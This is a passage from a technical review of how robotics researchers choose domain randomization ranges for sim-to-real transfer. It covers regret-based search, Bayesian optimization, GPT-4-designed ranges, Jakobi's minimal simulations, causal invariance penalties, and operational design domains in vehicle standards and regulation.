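A search for worst cases has the same problem in a stronger form, because an impossible simulation gives the lowest return. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports an adversary that built mazes with unreachable goals. An agent learns nothing from such mazes, since every policy fails in them.

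Their method, PAIRED, measures regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a simulation and the best that any policy could achieve there:

regret(π, ξ) = (best possible return in ξ) − J(π, ξ)

Regret is the best possible return in a maze minus the return of the policy in training. In an impossible maze both returns are equally low, so the regret is zero. Nobody knows the best possible return in a new maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second policy, the antagonist. A third network designs the maze, and both policies attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the average return of the policy in training. The maze designer and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the policy in training learns to lower it.

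Regret also tends to make the mazes harder gradually. Reaching the goal quickly earns more reward, so the gap between the two policies' rewards is largest on an easy maze that only the antagonist can solve. Once the other policy learns to solve it, the designer has to produce a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested the policies on mazes drawn by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's policies reached the goal in 40 percent of attempts, compared with 10 percent after worst-case training and none after uniform sampling. In another, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 18 percent of attempts and the others never did. Randomly placed walls almost never form long corridors, so uniform sampling offered little practice for these tests. Physical parameters such as friction and mass have less of this structure, so PAIRED's advantage may be smaller for them. The team's only test with a simulated robot,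 a hopper, compared PAIRED with worst-case training but not with uniform sampling. Once the worst-case adversary was allowed to be as strong as the robot, it reduced the robot's reward to zero, while PAIRED kept the task solvable.

The antagonist's skill limits the accuracy of the regret estimate. If neither policy can solve a difficult but possible maze, the maze's estimated regret is zero, and the search treats it as impossible.

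### Three objectives on one box

A made-up example with two parameters shows how these objectives weight the same simulations. A robot has to push a crate to a mark. The crate is light or heavy and the floor is slippery or rough, which gives four simulations. Suppose only three policies exist, with the following scores out of 100.

| Policy | Light, slippery | Heavy, slippery | Light, rough | Heavy, rough |
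|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 100 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Firm push | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Hard push | 30 | 40 | 60 | 10 |

The motors are too weak for the heavy crate on the rough floor, although a hard push moves it a little. Suppose the robot currently uses the gentle push. The next table shows the share of further training each simulation would get under each objective, and the policy that scores best by that objective.

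| Objective | Light, slippery | Heavy, slippery | Light, rough | Heavy, rough | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Gentle, average 57.5 |
| Worst half | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Firm, average 37.5 |
| Worst quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Hard, score 10 |
| Largest regret | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | Firm, regret 25 |

The worst quarter contains only the crate that the robot can't move. Training on it raises the score there by 10 points but lowers it by 70 with the light crate on the slippery floor. Choosing simulations by regret largely avoids the immovable crate, because no policy can fall more than 10 points short of the best score there. The gentle push falls 35 points short with the light crate on the rough floor, so all the weight goes there.

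Each objective sets a different requirement. An average describes performance over many uses only if the simulations are as common in training as in the robot's work. Adding a second rough floor with the same scores as the first would give the firm push the higher average, 50 to 45, without changing any policy. A worst-case objective guarantees a minimum score, but the hard push's minimum of 10 is nearly worthless. Minimizing the largest regret keeps the score close to the best achievable result, here within 25 points in every simulation. It doesn't guarantee any particular score, so it can't assure someone that the heavy crate will be moved.

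Dennis and colleagues connect these objectives to older rules for decisions under ignorance: Laplace's rule treats all cases as equally likely, Wald's maximizes the worst score, and Savage's minimizes the largest regret. In an example they give, one policy scores 75 in each of five simulations. Five others each score 100 in four simulations and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different one. However the designer weights the simulations, at least one of the five risky policies averages 80 or more and beats the safe one. A designer who needs a policy that never fails therefore can't always get it by adjusting a randomization distribution. Wald's and Savage's rules both select the safe policy here.

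### Returns on the robot

The searches so far never consult the real robot. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, treat its performance as the objective:

maximize over φ: J_real(π_φ), where π_φ is the best policy for the distribution P_φ

Evaluating a single φ means training a policy and then running it on the target machine. Unlike fitting ranges to recorded data, this doesn't require the simulated motion to resemble the real motion, as long as the policy works. Vuong and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of distributions, keeps the best and centres the next batch on them. Average return rose by 102 percent for a simulated hopper and 80 percent for a two-legged walker. However, the "real" target was a second simulator, and the search started from a variance of 1 for every parameter,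 whatever its units. The gains show that the distribution matters a great deal, but not that the search beats an engineer who has chosen the ranges with care.

*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayRn, which needs fewer robot trials. BayRn fits a statistical model that predicts the return on the real robot from the distribution's settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries a distribution whose predicted return is high or very uncertain. Each trial yields only a score, which an operator can enter by hand.

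The team tested BayRn on a motor-driven pendulum that has to swing itself upright and a robot arm that has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. They trained 20 policies per method and ran each five times. On the pendulum, policies trained on the data-sheet values alone failed completely. Typical policies from both fixed randomization and BayRn passed the success threshold, but those from fixed randomization were much less consistent. BayRn also did better on the ball task, where the arm repeats a planned motion without watching the ball and so can't correct errors.

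The values BayRn selects may compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulator, as DROPO's fitted masses did for the hopper. BayRn also can't distinguish a bad distribution from an unlucky training run, since both produce a low score. The search's requirement is a good score on this robot under the conditions of the trials, but the resulting ranges don't show what those conditions were.

### Language models as range designers

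An experienced engineer can exclude most ranges using general knowledge of physics. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4, a language model, to supply that knowledge. GPT-4 first writes a reward function, and the software trains an initial policy without randomization. The software then changes one simulator parameter at a time, over preset values, and records the lowest and highest at which the policy still succeeds. GPT-4 uses these limits to choose which parameters to vary and picks a range for each within its limits. The team generated 16 sets of ranges, trained policies on all of them and tested every one on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1. The target was 2 metres per second on a 5-metre track.

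| Reward function | Ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4 | The full tested limits | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| GPT-4 | Random, within the tested limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, without the tested limits | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, within the tested limits, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
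| GPT-4 | Cross-entropy search, within the tested limits | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 | BayRn, within the tested limits | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 4.00 |

The best of the 16 sets reached 1.83 metres per second, but the team identified it by running all 16 on the robot, so the average is the fairer figure. GPT-4 clearly outperformed random choice within the same limits. Its lead over using the full limits, 1.66 to 1.43, is small compared with the spread of results. The limits made the largest difference. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cutoff. Evidently, general knowledge about friction had to be combined with simulation tests of what this policy could handle.

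The same method had more mixed results on a robot hand that had to rotate a cube. On average, its policies turned the cube further than the human-designed ones but dropped it sooner. The method was also used to train a robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task with no existing ranges to copy. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for about 15 seconds on average, with a person loosely tethered to it for support.

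GPT-4's output also included reasons for its ranges, which none of the numerical searches provide. It limited restitution, or bounciness, to the lower half of the allowed values, with the explanation "we're not focusing on bouncing", and gave gravity a small range to represent slight slopes. A stated reason may not be why the range works, but an engineer can check it against the robot's intended use. For example, the explanation for restitution makes it clear that a robot that had to run across a trampoline would need a different range.

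Language models have not replaced fixed ranges everywhere. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies joint stiffness and damping by factors drawn once from 0.3 to 3.0, the same range OpenAI used for damping in 2018. Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, start the search from a real failure. Their robot uses a model that predicts the result of a skill, such as placing an object in a box. When a prediction is wrong, the software reconstructs the scene in simulation. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator was right and the prediction model needs more training. The software then searches for simulated scenes in which the objects stand in the same relations as before the failure and the model's predictions are most uncertain. The robot's experience therefore guides the choice of simulations, but only after a failure.

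### What the search leaves to the designer

DrEureka takes the parameter list and the values to test as inputs, although Ma and colleagues describe it as working without human intervention. The other searches also depend on choices that someone made beforehand.

| Method | Fixed before the search |
|---|---|
| EPOpt, hopper | four parameters, with torso mass from 3 to 9; the fraction ε |
| Robust adversarial training | where the forces act and how strong they may be |
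| Active domain randomization | the range of each parameter; the reference simulation |
| PAIRED, mazes | a grid of fixed size with at most 50 blocks |
| BayRn, pendulum | two masses and two lengths, with means within 20 percent of the data sheet |
| DrEureka, walking | 13 parameters and the values to test for each |

*BayRnTune* (2023), a successor to BayRn, also has preset limits, such as 0.8 to 2 times normal friction for two of its simulated robots.

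The way the search space is described can decide whether the search works. Dennis and colleagues tried a version of PAIRED in which the maze designer moved across the grid square by square and could put a block on each. Policies trained with this version solved mazes with paths about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 in the published version. They suspect that an untrained designer working this way produces mostly impossible mazes, where both policies fail and the regret gives the designer no guidance.

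Search can also make a careless limit more harmful. If a hundredth of the box is impossible, uniform sampling wastes about a hundredth of its draws, while a search for worst cases may take most of its draws from that part. In the crate example, removing the heavy crate on the rough floor changes the worst-case choice from the hard push to the firm one but does not change the choices by average or by regret. A designer who uses a worst-case search therefore has to know which conditions are impossible, which is some of the knowledge the search was supposed to replace.

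Like ADR, these searches can't vary a property that has no parameter, but training on other variations may still help. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with its torso mass fixed at 6 while friction, damping and inertia varied. The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass also varied. Training with Pinto and colleagues' forces had a similar benefit. Both results concern mechanical properties that affect the robot's motion in related ways, so they don't show whether the same benefit extends to visual effects such as reflections.

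## The case for varying only what the task does not depend on

A search can choose how often each simulated condition appears in training, but someone still has to decide which parameters should vary at all. Some researchers decide by asking what the right action depends on. They keep those relations approximately correct in the simulator and vary everything else so widely that no policy can exploit it. On this view, wall colour should vary widely because the task doesn't depend on it, while friction, which does affect the task, should stay within a narrow range.

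### Jakobi's base set

Jakobi (1997) described this method in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, twenty years before Tobin and colleagues trained a network on simulated scenes with checkerboard textures. Jakobi evolved small neural networks as controllers over many generations, favouring those with the best average score over several simulated trials.

Any simulator gets some things roughly right and fills the gaps with arbitrary values. Jakobi's method requires the designer to separate the two:

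1. List the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, and model them. This list is the base set.
2. Vary every other aspect of the simulation from trial to trial, so much that a controller relying on it can't score well consistently.
3. Vary the base set slightly, also from trial to trial, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

A controller that still succeeds should depend only on the base set and tolerate small errors in it.

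The values have to change between trials because a controller can exploit noise that is always there. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) compared controllers evolved with no sensor and motor noise, the amount measured on the robot, and double that amount. One controller from the noisiest simulation steered towards a lamp using two light sensors. When the simulated robot faced the lamp, neither reading was quite strong enough to drive it forward, but noise occasionally pushed the readings over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced. Controllers evolved with the measured noise matched their simulated behaviour best, though the researchers judged this by eye from five runs per condition.

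### A maze without a junction

In Jakobi's first test of the full method, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side and had to turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulator represented the junction with two straight corridors, moving the virtual robot from the first to the middle of the second, facing the wall. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so their readings in a T-maze match those in a straight corridor almost everywhere. The exception is behind the robot after the switch, where the simulator has a wall and a real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest.

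The other test used a robot with a camera, hanging from a frame above a black arena. The robot had to move to a white triangle and avoid a white square while overhead lamps flashed at different rates. Jakobi's simulation used only the fact that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 15, points on the black walls almost always measured 13 or less and points on the white shapes 14 or more, so it did not model the lamps.

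| | T-maze | Triangle and square |
|---|---|---|
| Base set | response to motor commands; infrared readings from straight walls; response of the light sensors | response to motor commands; brightness bands of walls and shapes |
| Made unreliable | readings from the wall behind the robot; corridor width, 13 to 23 cm; corridor length, 40 to 60 cm | brightness of floor and ceiling, 0 to 15; how brightness changes within each band |
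| Varied slightly | wheel speeds; the distances at which the infrared sensors respond | camera angle; corners of the shapes, by up to 5 cm; momentum |
| Successes on the real robot | 60 of 60 | 195 of 200 |

These are strong results for such crude simulators, the first of which took about 300 lines of code. One real corridor was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training, and the robot turned correctly in all 20 trials there. Controllers that an earlier team had evolved on the real robot for the triangle task worked about 80 percent of the time in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. However, Jakobi also changed the type of network, because the old type never became reliable in the varied simulation, and did not compare the results with those of controllers evolved in the same simulators without the variation. The experiments therefore show that a simulator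 can leave out most of the world, but not how much each kind of variation contributed.

A controller can learn to use something that varies in training rather than ignore it. Jakobi lists the side of the lamp among the aspects to randomize, although the correct turn depends on it. If the lamp were always on the left, a controller could succeed by always turning left. Randomizing the side rules this out, and the controller learns to use the lamp instead because it can sense it.

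*Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) extended the method to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. The simulator was accurate only for successful walking. It did not model what happens when legs collide or the belly drags on the floor, because a robot that walks properly does neither. The base set therefore depends on the intended behaviour, and this version of the method begins by precisely defining the task and the conditions in which the robot must perform it. The evolved controllers transferred to the real robot.

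The designer may not always need to list every aspect by hand. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton added noise to a neural network's weights each time the program built a controller. The simulated walkers evolved this way kept their performance when ground friction began to vary, while walkers evolved without the noise got worse. Stanton used the change in friction as a stand-in for the move from simulation to reality, so this is only indirect evidence about real robots.

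### Randomization as an intervention

Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, helps explain why Jakobi's second step works. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention sets a variable directly, so its usual causes no longer affect it and the arrows leading into it disappear. Randomizing a texture also removes these arrows, because the random number generator becomes the texture's only cause.

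Suppose a robot must reach left or right for a mug, in simulated scenes copied from two real kitchens. The mug is usually on the left in the kitchen with a wooden counter and on the right in the one with a tiled counter. The kitchen thus affects both the counter's texture and the mug's position, and the position determines which action earns the reward. Other objects partly hide the mug, so its visible outline indicates the correct side in only 88 percent of images. The table shows 200 scenes before and after the designer randomizes the texture.

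| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the left, wooden counter | 95 | 50 |
| Mug on the left, tiled counter | 5 | 50 |
| Mug on the right, wooden counter | 5 | 50 |
| Mug on the right, tiled counter | 95 | 50 |
| Success of reaching left over wood and right over tiles | 95% | 50% |
| Success of reaching for the visible outline | 88% | 88% |

Before randomization, the counter's texture predicts the mug's position better than the mug's outline does, so a policy that relies on one cue will do best with the counter. After randomization, the counter predicts the position no better than chance, while the outline is as useful as before. The new textures could be checkerboards, since they only need to be unrelated to the mug's position.

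*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical method. The method uses data from several environments, such as an undisturbed one and others where someone has intervened. For every possible set of variables, it tests whether one formula predicts the target equally well in all the environments. It selects as causes only the variables that belong to every set that passes. At a 95 percent confidence level, the chance of selecting a false cause is at most 5 percent.

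In the kitchen, the texture fails the test because success when relying on it falls from 95 to 50 percent, while the outline passes. A variable that passes may be a cause, but passing doesn't prove it. The outline is an effect of the mug's position, but a robot can still rely on it because the relation between the two stays the same.

Two of the method's conditions matter for simulation. The data must come from more than one environment, because within a single environment every correlation is equally stable and the method can't identify any causes. The interventions must not act on the target itself. If someone changed which side earned the reward, even the outline would stop predicting the reward. The method is also slow. With 20 variables there are already more than a million sets to test, so it can't work directly on camera images.

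### Penalizing uneven performance

A neural network can learn from images directly if its training penalizes unstable relations. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a penalty called V-REx. Let R₁ to Rₘ be the network's average errors, or risks, in m training environments. Training minimizes

β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + R₁ + … + Rₘ

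The variance is zero when the network does equally well everywhere. The designer chooses β, the weight on equality, and a β of 0 gives ordinary training.

Suppose the designer of the kitchens has only weakened the link between counter and mug, so that the counter indicates the correct side in 95 percent of scenes in one environment and 85 percent in another.

| Cue | Error in the first environment | Error in the second | Sum | Variance | Total with β = 50 |
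|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.325 |
| Outline | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Ordinary training selects the counter because it has the lower sum. Any β above 16 reverses the choice. If the designer had drawn the textures independently of the mug's position, the counter would have been useless as a cue and no penalty would have been necessary. V-REx is therefore most relevant when randomization has weakened a misleading correlation without removing it.

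Krueger and colleagues tested the penalty on a network that had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit coloured red or green. Green indicated a high digit 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 17.1 percent accuracy on the test, far below guessing, and V-REx reached 68.7 percent. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.0 percent, so removing the misleading cue worked slightly better than penalizing its use.

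### When two situations are equivalent

A policy's actions affect what happens next, so a designer checking whether a variation is harmless has to consider more than the immediate reward. Bisimulation formalizes this check. Two situations are bisimilar if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to situations that are themselves bisimilar.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper changes what the camera records, but not where the dishes are, how dirty they are or what happens when the robot scrubs one. The kitchens with the old and new wallpaper are therefore bisimilar.

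When environments look different but share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards, a policy provably needs only the causal ancestors of the reward, under certain assumptions. These ancestors are the reward's direct causes, the causes of those causes and so on. In a common test with a pole balanced on a cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. A controller also needs their velocities, which determine the later positions and angles, so a designer who kept only the direct causes of the reward would leave out information the policy needs.

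### A robot arm in unrealistic rooms

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses these ideas to explain domain randomization. It treats each randomized scene as an intervention and states two theorems.

The identifiability theorem assumes that the state is a list of variables and that the reward is a linear function of them with Gaussian noise. Training that includes an intervention on every variable is then enough to identify the direct causes of the reward. The corresponding result by Peters and colleagues requires at least one separate intervention on each variable other than the target.

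Mozifian and colleagues call an intervention valid if it improves generalization. Under their validity theorem, every intervention is valid if the resulting task is bisimilar to the original. They argue that training should vary the same aspects of the scene that vary in reality, but neither theorem requires those variations to look real.

They tested this with a seven-jointed robot arm that had to touch a target. In simulation, they randomized the background colour and the colour and texture of the table. They also shifted and cropped the camera images at random. Their method, IBIT, adds an explicit invariance objective. It trains the network's internal summaries of two images to be as far apart as the situations differ in behaviour:

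distance = difference in reward + γ · difference in predicted next situations

Here γ is a factor below 1 that discounts the future. Two images of the same arm position against different backgrounds should therefore get nearly the same summary. A second version, IBIT-REx, adds the V-REx penalty. The comparison method, DrQ, had the same kinds of visual variation but no invariance objective.

| Method | Successful reaches on the real arm |
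|---|---|
| IBIT | 8 of 10 |
| IBIT-REx | 7 of 10 |
| DrQ, without an invariance objective | 5 of 10 |

The reaches show that a policy can transfer after training in scenes that nobody tried to make realistic, but they are weak evidence for the invariance objective. If IBIT and DrQ were equally good, a gap of three or more successes in ten trials would occur about a quarter of the time. The team also tested only the best policy from each method. The task had a single goal, and the policies received the arm's joint readings as well as images, so they could in principle have learned much of the movement without the camera.

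The simulated tests support the objective better. Mozifian and colleagues trained each method ten times on several tasks. Policies without the objective learned the training scenes but failed with unseen backgrounds, while both versions of IBIT generalized on most tasks. Presumably, even with random textures, a network that trains on a limited number of backgrounds can learn separate responses to them, and the objective discourages this.

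### Why the theorems do not cover friction

Mozifian and colleagues' theory does not support their suggestion that a designer could also vary an object's mass, or use an extreme friction coefficient that no real task would include. They define randomization as a change in how the simulator turns a state into an image, but friction changes what happens after an action. In the worked example, if the cart has an error of 1 and makes no correction, its next error is 1 when a = 1 and 2.4 when a = 2.4. The same action has different results, so the two carts are not bisimilar, and no single gain is best for both.

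Counting friction as part of the state would not justify training a policy to ignore it. The dynamics would then be the same in every simulation, and varying friction would be a legitimate intervention. But friction would also be a cause of future rewards, so the policy should use it, as Jakobi's robot used the lamp. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every observation reveals the underlying state, but a single image of a floor rarely reveals how slippery it is. A later section discusses whether a policy can infer such a value from experience.

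Camera position is a less obvious case. Moving the camera doesn't change the physics, but if nothing in the image shows where the camera is, the same image may correspond to two mug positions that require different actions. Varying the camera position is therefore harmless only if the image still shows where the mug is relative to the robot.

| What varies | Does the best action depend on it? | What the argument supports |
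|---|---|---|
| Colour of the wall | No | any colours, realistic or not |
| Colours of the faces on OpenAI's block | Yes, they help show which way the block is turned | almost no variation |
| Camera position | Not if the image still shows where things are relative to the robot | variation within that limit |
| Friction and mass | Usually | no support from the theorems; small variation around a good estimate under Jakobi's third step |
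| Side of the lamp in the T-maze | Yes, and the robot can sense it | both sides equally often, so that the controller has to use the lamp |

Jakobi's method gives a better argument for varying physics than the theorems do. Its third step varies base-set quantities only to make a controller tolerate the designer's errors, which justifies a range about as wide as those errors. Much wider ranges need a different justification, such as that the policy can adapt.

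The validity theorem's guarantee is too strong even for visual changes. Bisimilarity ensures that a variation doesn't change the best action, but not that training on it helps. Peters and colleagues point out that intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others gives no information about causes. Randomizing the colour of a wall behind the camera would be just as uninformative. The linear Gaussian model is a further limitation because rewards in robotics are rarely linear. For example, the puck-pushing task of Peng and colleagues has an all-or-nothing reward.

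### How dependable invariance objectives are

Later tests of V-REx are less encouraging than the earlier results on coloured digits. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of those earlier results used settings tuned on the test data. They also tested V-REx on DomainBed, a collection of tests, and chose the settings without looking at the test data. V-REx averaged 52.1 percent accuracy on DomainBed's coloured digits, compared with 52.0 percent for ordinary training. On three other image collections, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. However, V-REx did better than ordinary training on two simulated control tasks with misleading cues added to the observations.

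The penalty can also do harm when some environments are unavoidably harder. Any policy will make more errors in a dim kitchen than in a bright one, so making the errors equal may mean performing worse in the bright kitchen. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx did poorly in tests where the amount of noise differed between environments. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, criticized V-REx for lacking a theoretical justification and proposed a slightly different penalty. Mozifian and colleagues reported unstable training with V-REx and had to tune their methods separately for each task.

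The best-known alternative, invariant risk minimization (IRM), has similar problems. It is designed to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a linear setting, IRM needs more training environments than there are misleading features. With ten such features and ten environments, the solution that scores best on IRM's objective still uses some of them. A simulator can produce environments with little effort, so roboticists can meet this requirement more easily than people who work with photographs, but only for features the simulator can vary.

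*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example in which a practical version of IRM relies on a misleading cue more than ordinary training does. Adding environments helps only if the cue disagrees with the correct answer between 29 and 71 percent of the time, averaged over all environments. A cue drawn independently at random, like the counter texture after randomization, disagrees half the time. Randomizing a cue thoroughly therefore seems more reliable than varying it a little and relying on a penalty to remove the remaining dependence.

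More recent work still depends on someone arranging the variation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, builds training sets in which the misleading cues differ in strength, because invariant risk minimization (IRM) works only if those cues vary while the useful relations stay fixed. The designer therefore has to know in advance which cues might mislead the model. Sadeghi and Levine's drone crashed into a reflective glass door, and no invariance objective could have prepared it for that, because reflections never varied in its training hallways.

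### Useful cues that are not causes

Randomization can also remove information that a robot could have used. The look of rubber helps predict its grip because both result from the material, even though the look does not cause the grip. Randomizing colour and friction separately removes this link, just as randomizing the texture removed the link between the counter and the mug. The robot then has to touch an object to find out how slippery it is.

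A designer can't tell from a causal graph whether that loss is worthwhile, because the answer depends on where the robot will work. Krueger and colleagues note that a predictor can sometimes make good use of non-causal relations, and Jakobi acknowledges that a minimal simulation prevents evolution from exploiting aspects of the environment that the designer did not think of. If the robot will work in a factory where every rubber part is black, the designer could keep black paired with high friction in the simulator, but in a home with black plastic bowls, that pairing would teach the robot to expect more friction than the bowls have.

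## The case for writing the operating conditions down

Whether a robot may treat black objects as rubber depends on where it will work. Safety engineers want the designer to write down the robot's intended operating conditions before training starts, then derive the training and test simulations from them. If the randomization ranges come from judgement, measurement or a search instead, an operator has to infer from the ranges what the robot is meant to do and where.

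Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who has defined a self-driving vehicle's operating conditions must show that the vehicle operates safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer can't show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to narrow the conditions. That would restrict where the operator may use the machine, whereas ADR changes only the training when it narrows a range because a policy performs badly.

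### The operational design domain

The car industry calls the declared conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineers' association SAE International titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function, including limits on weather, place, time of day, and road and traffic features. One example in the standard is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

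The same standard grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 system drives by itself, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its ODD, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

Whether a system has left its operational design domain can depend on how long a condition lasts as well as on its value. For example, SAE International describes a Level 3 system that requires visible lane lines. The system can cross a short stretch of faded lines by following a digital map or the car ahead, but it prompts the user to take over if the lines stay hidden for longer.

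ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for ODDs and arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy with three main branches. The last column of the table adds simulator parameters that each branch might affect.

| Branch | Conditions it includes | Possible simulator parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | zones, lanes, road edges and surfaces, junctions, roadworks | road layout, friction |
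| Environmental conditions | temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, data connection | lighting, camera noise, friction |
| Dynamic elements | other road users, the vehicle itself | number and speed of other vehicles, own speed |

Friction appears twice because it depends on both the road surface and the weather. Motor delay and brake wear have no obvious place in the table, and the standard covers the vehicle's internal condition in a separate annex.

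An ODD in this format can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it conditionally, for example by permitting driving in rain only below 50 kilometres per hour. ISO also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in which someone wants to use the vehicle. A city with snowy winters might be the target for a shuttle whose ODD excludes snow. The operator can compare the two to see when the shuttle has to stay in the depot.

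BSI, Britain's national standards body, published an earlier taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020. According to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), PAS 1883 informed the international standard, and its 2025 edition is now a guide to applying that standard. The new edition adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

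### Legal requirements in late 2026

The European Union makes the ODD part of a driverless vehicle's approval. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries and the vehicle must detect them. This includes detecting rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and road type. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving the ODD. At the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop in the safest possible place.

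The manufacturer must also derive test scenarios from the ODD and support the numbers in those scenarios with evidence, such as recordings of real driving. For critical scenarios, the values should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, not just what existing databases contain. These requirements concern testing, so a manufacturer could meet them with a vehicle trained under quite different conditions.

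*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules to exempt automated valet parking, since March 2026, from the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. Under the amendment, a parking system need not stop permanently if it only appears to have left its ODD because of a temporary positioning error. The amendment also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD during operation.

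In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement that the version for that agreement will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It was not yet in force at the beginning of December. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, under which each country decides through its own process what to incorporate into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. China has written its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new types from July 2027.

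The UN rules rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The ODD defines much of that use, so a vague ODD would weaken the argument.

Aviation guidance covers training more directly. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component. It asks developers to trace the ODD's parameters back to the system's operating conditions and to show that the data are complete and representative. EASA also asks for monitoring of whether inputs stay within the specified limits, in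 both range and distribution. This comes close to specifying a randomization distribution, because it covers how often values occur as well as how far they extend. The paper is not legally binding, but in November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

### From "moderate rain" to simulator ranges

Suppose an ODD permits driving in moderate rain, and a designer must turn this clause into randomization ranges for a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. The friction and noise values below are illustrative, since real ones would have to come from measurements with the car's own tyres and cameras.

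| Quantity | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 2.5 to 7.6 mm per hour | "moderate" has a common meteorological meaning |
| Friction between tyres and road | 0.4 to 0.7, compared with 0.8 when dry | good tyres, ordinary asphalt, no standing water |
| Camera noise, standard deviation | 1 to 4 percent of full brightness | a wiper keeps the lens mostly clear |
| Stopping distance | 21 to 32 m, compared with 19 m when dry | level road, brakes act after 0.5 seconds |

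The first assumption is about what "moderate" means. Britain's Met Office has used 0.5 to 4 millimetres per hour for steady rain, so two engineers could read the same clause and choose ranges that overlap only between 2.5 and 4. An ODD that gives the limits in millimetres per hour avoids this problem.

Friction is harder to infer from rainfall, because it also depends on tyre tread, drainage, the texture of the asphalt and the oil that has collected since the last rain. The road also stays wet after the rain stops, when a clause about rainfall no longer applies, so the designer needs a separate clause about the road surface.

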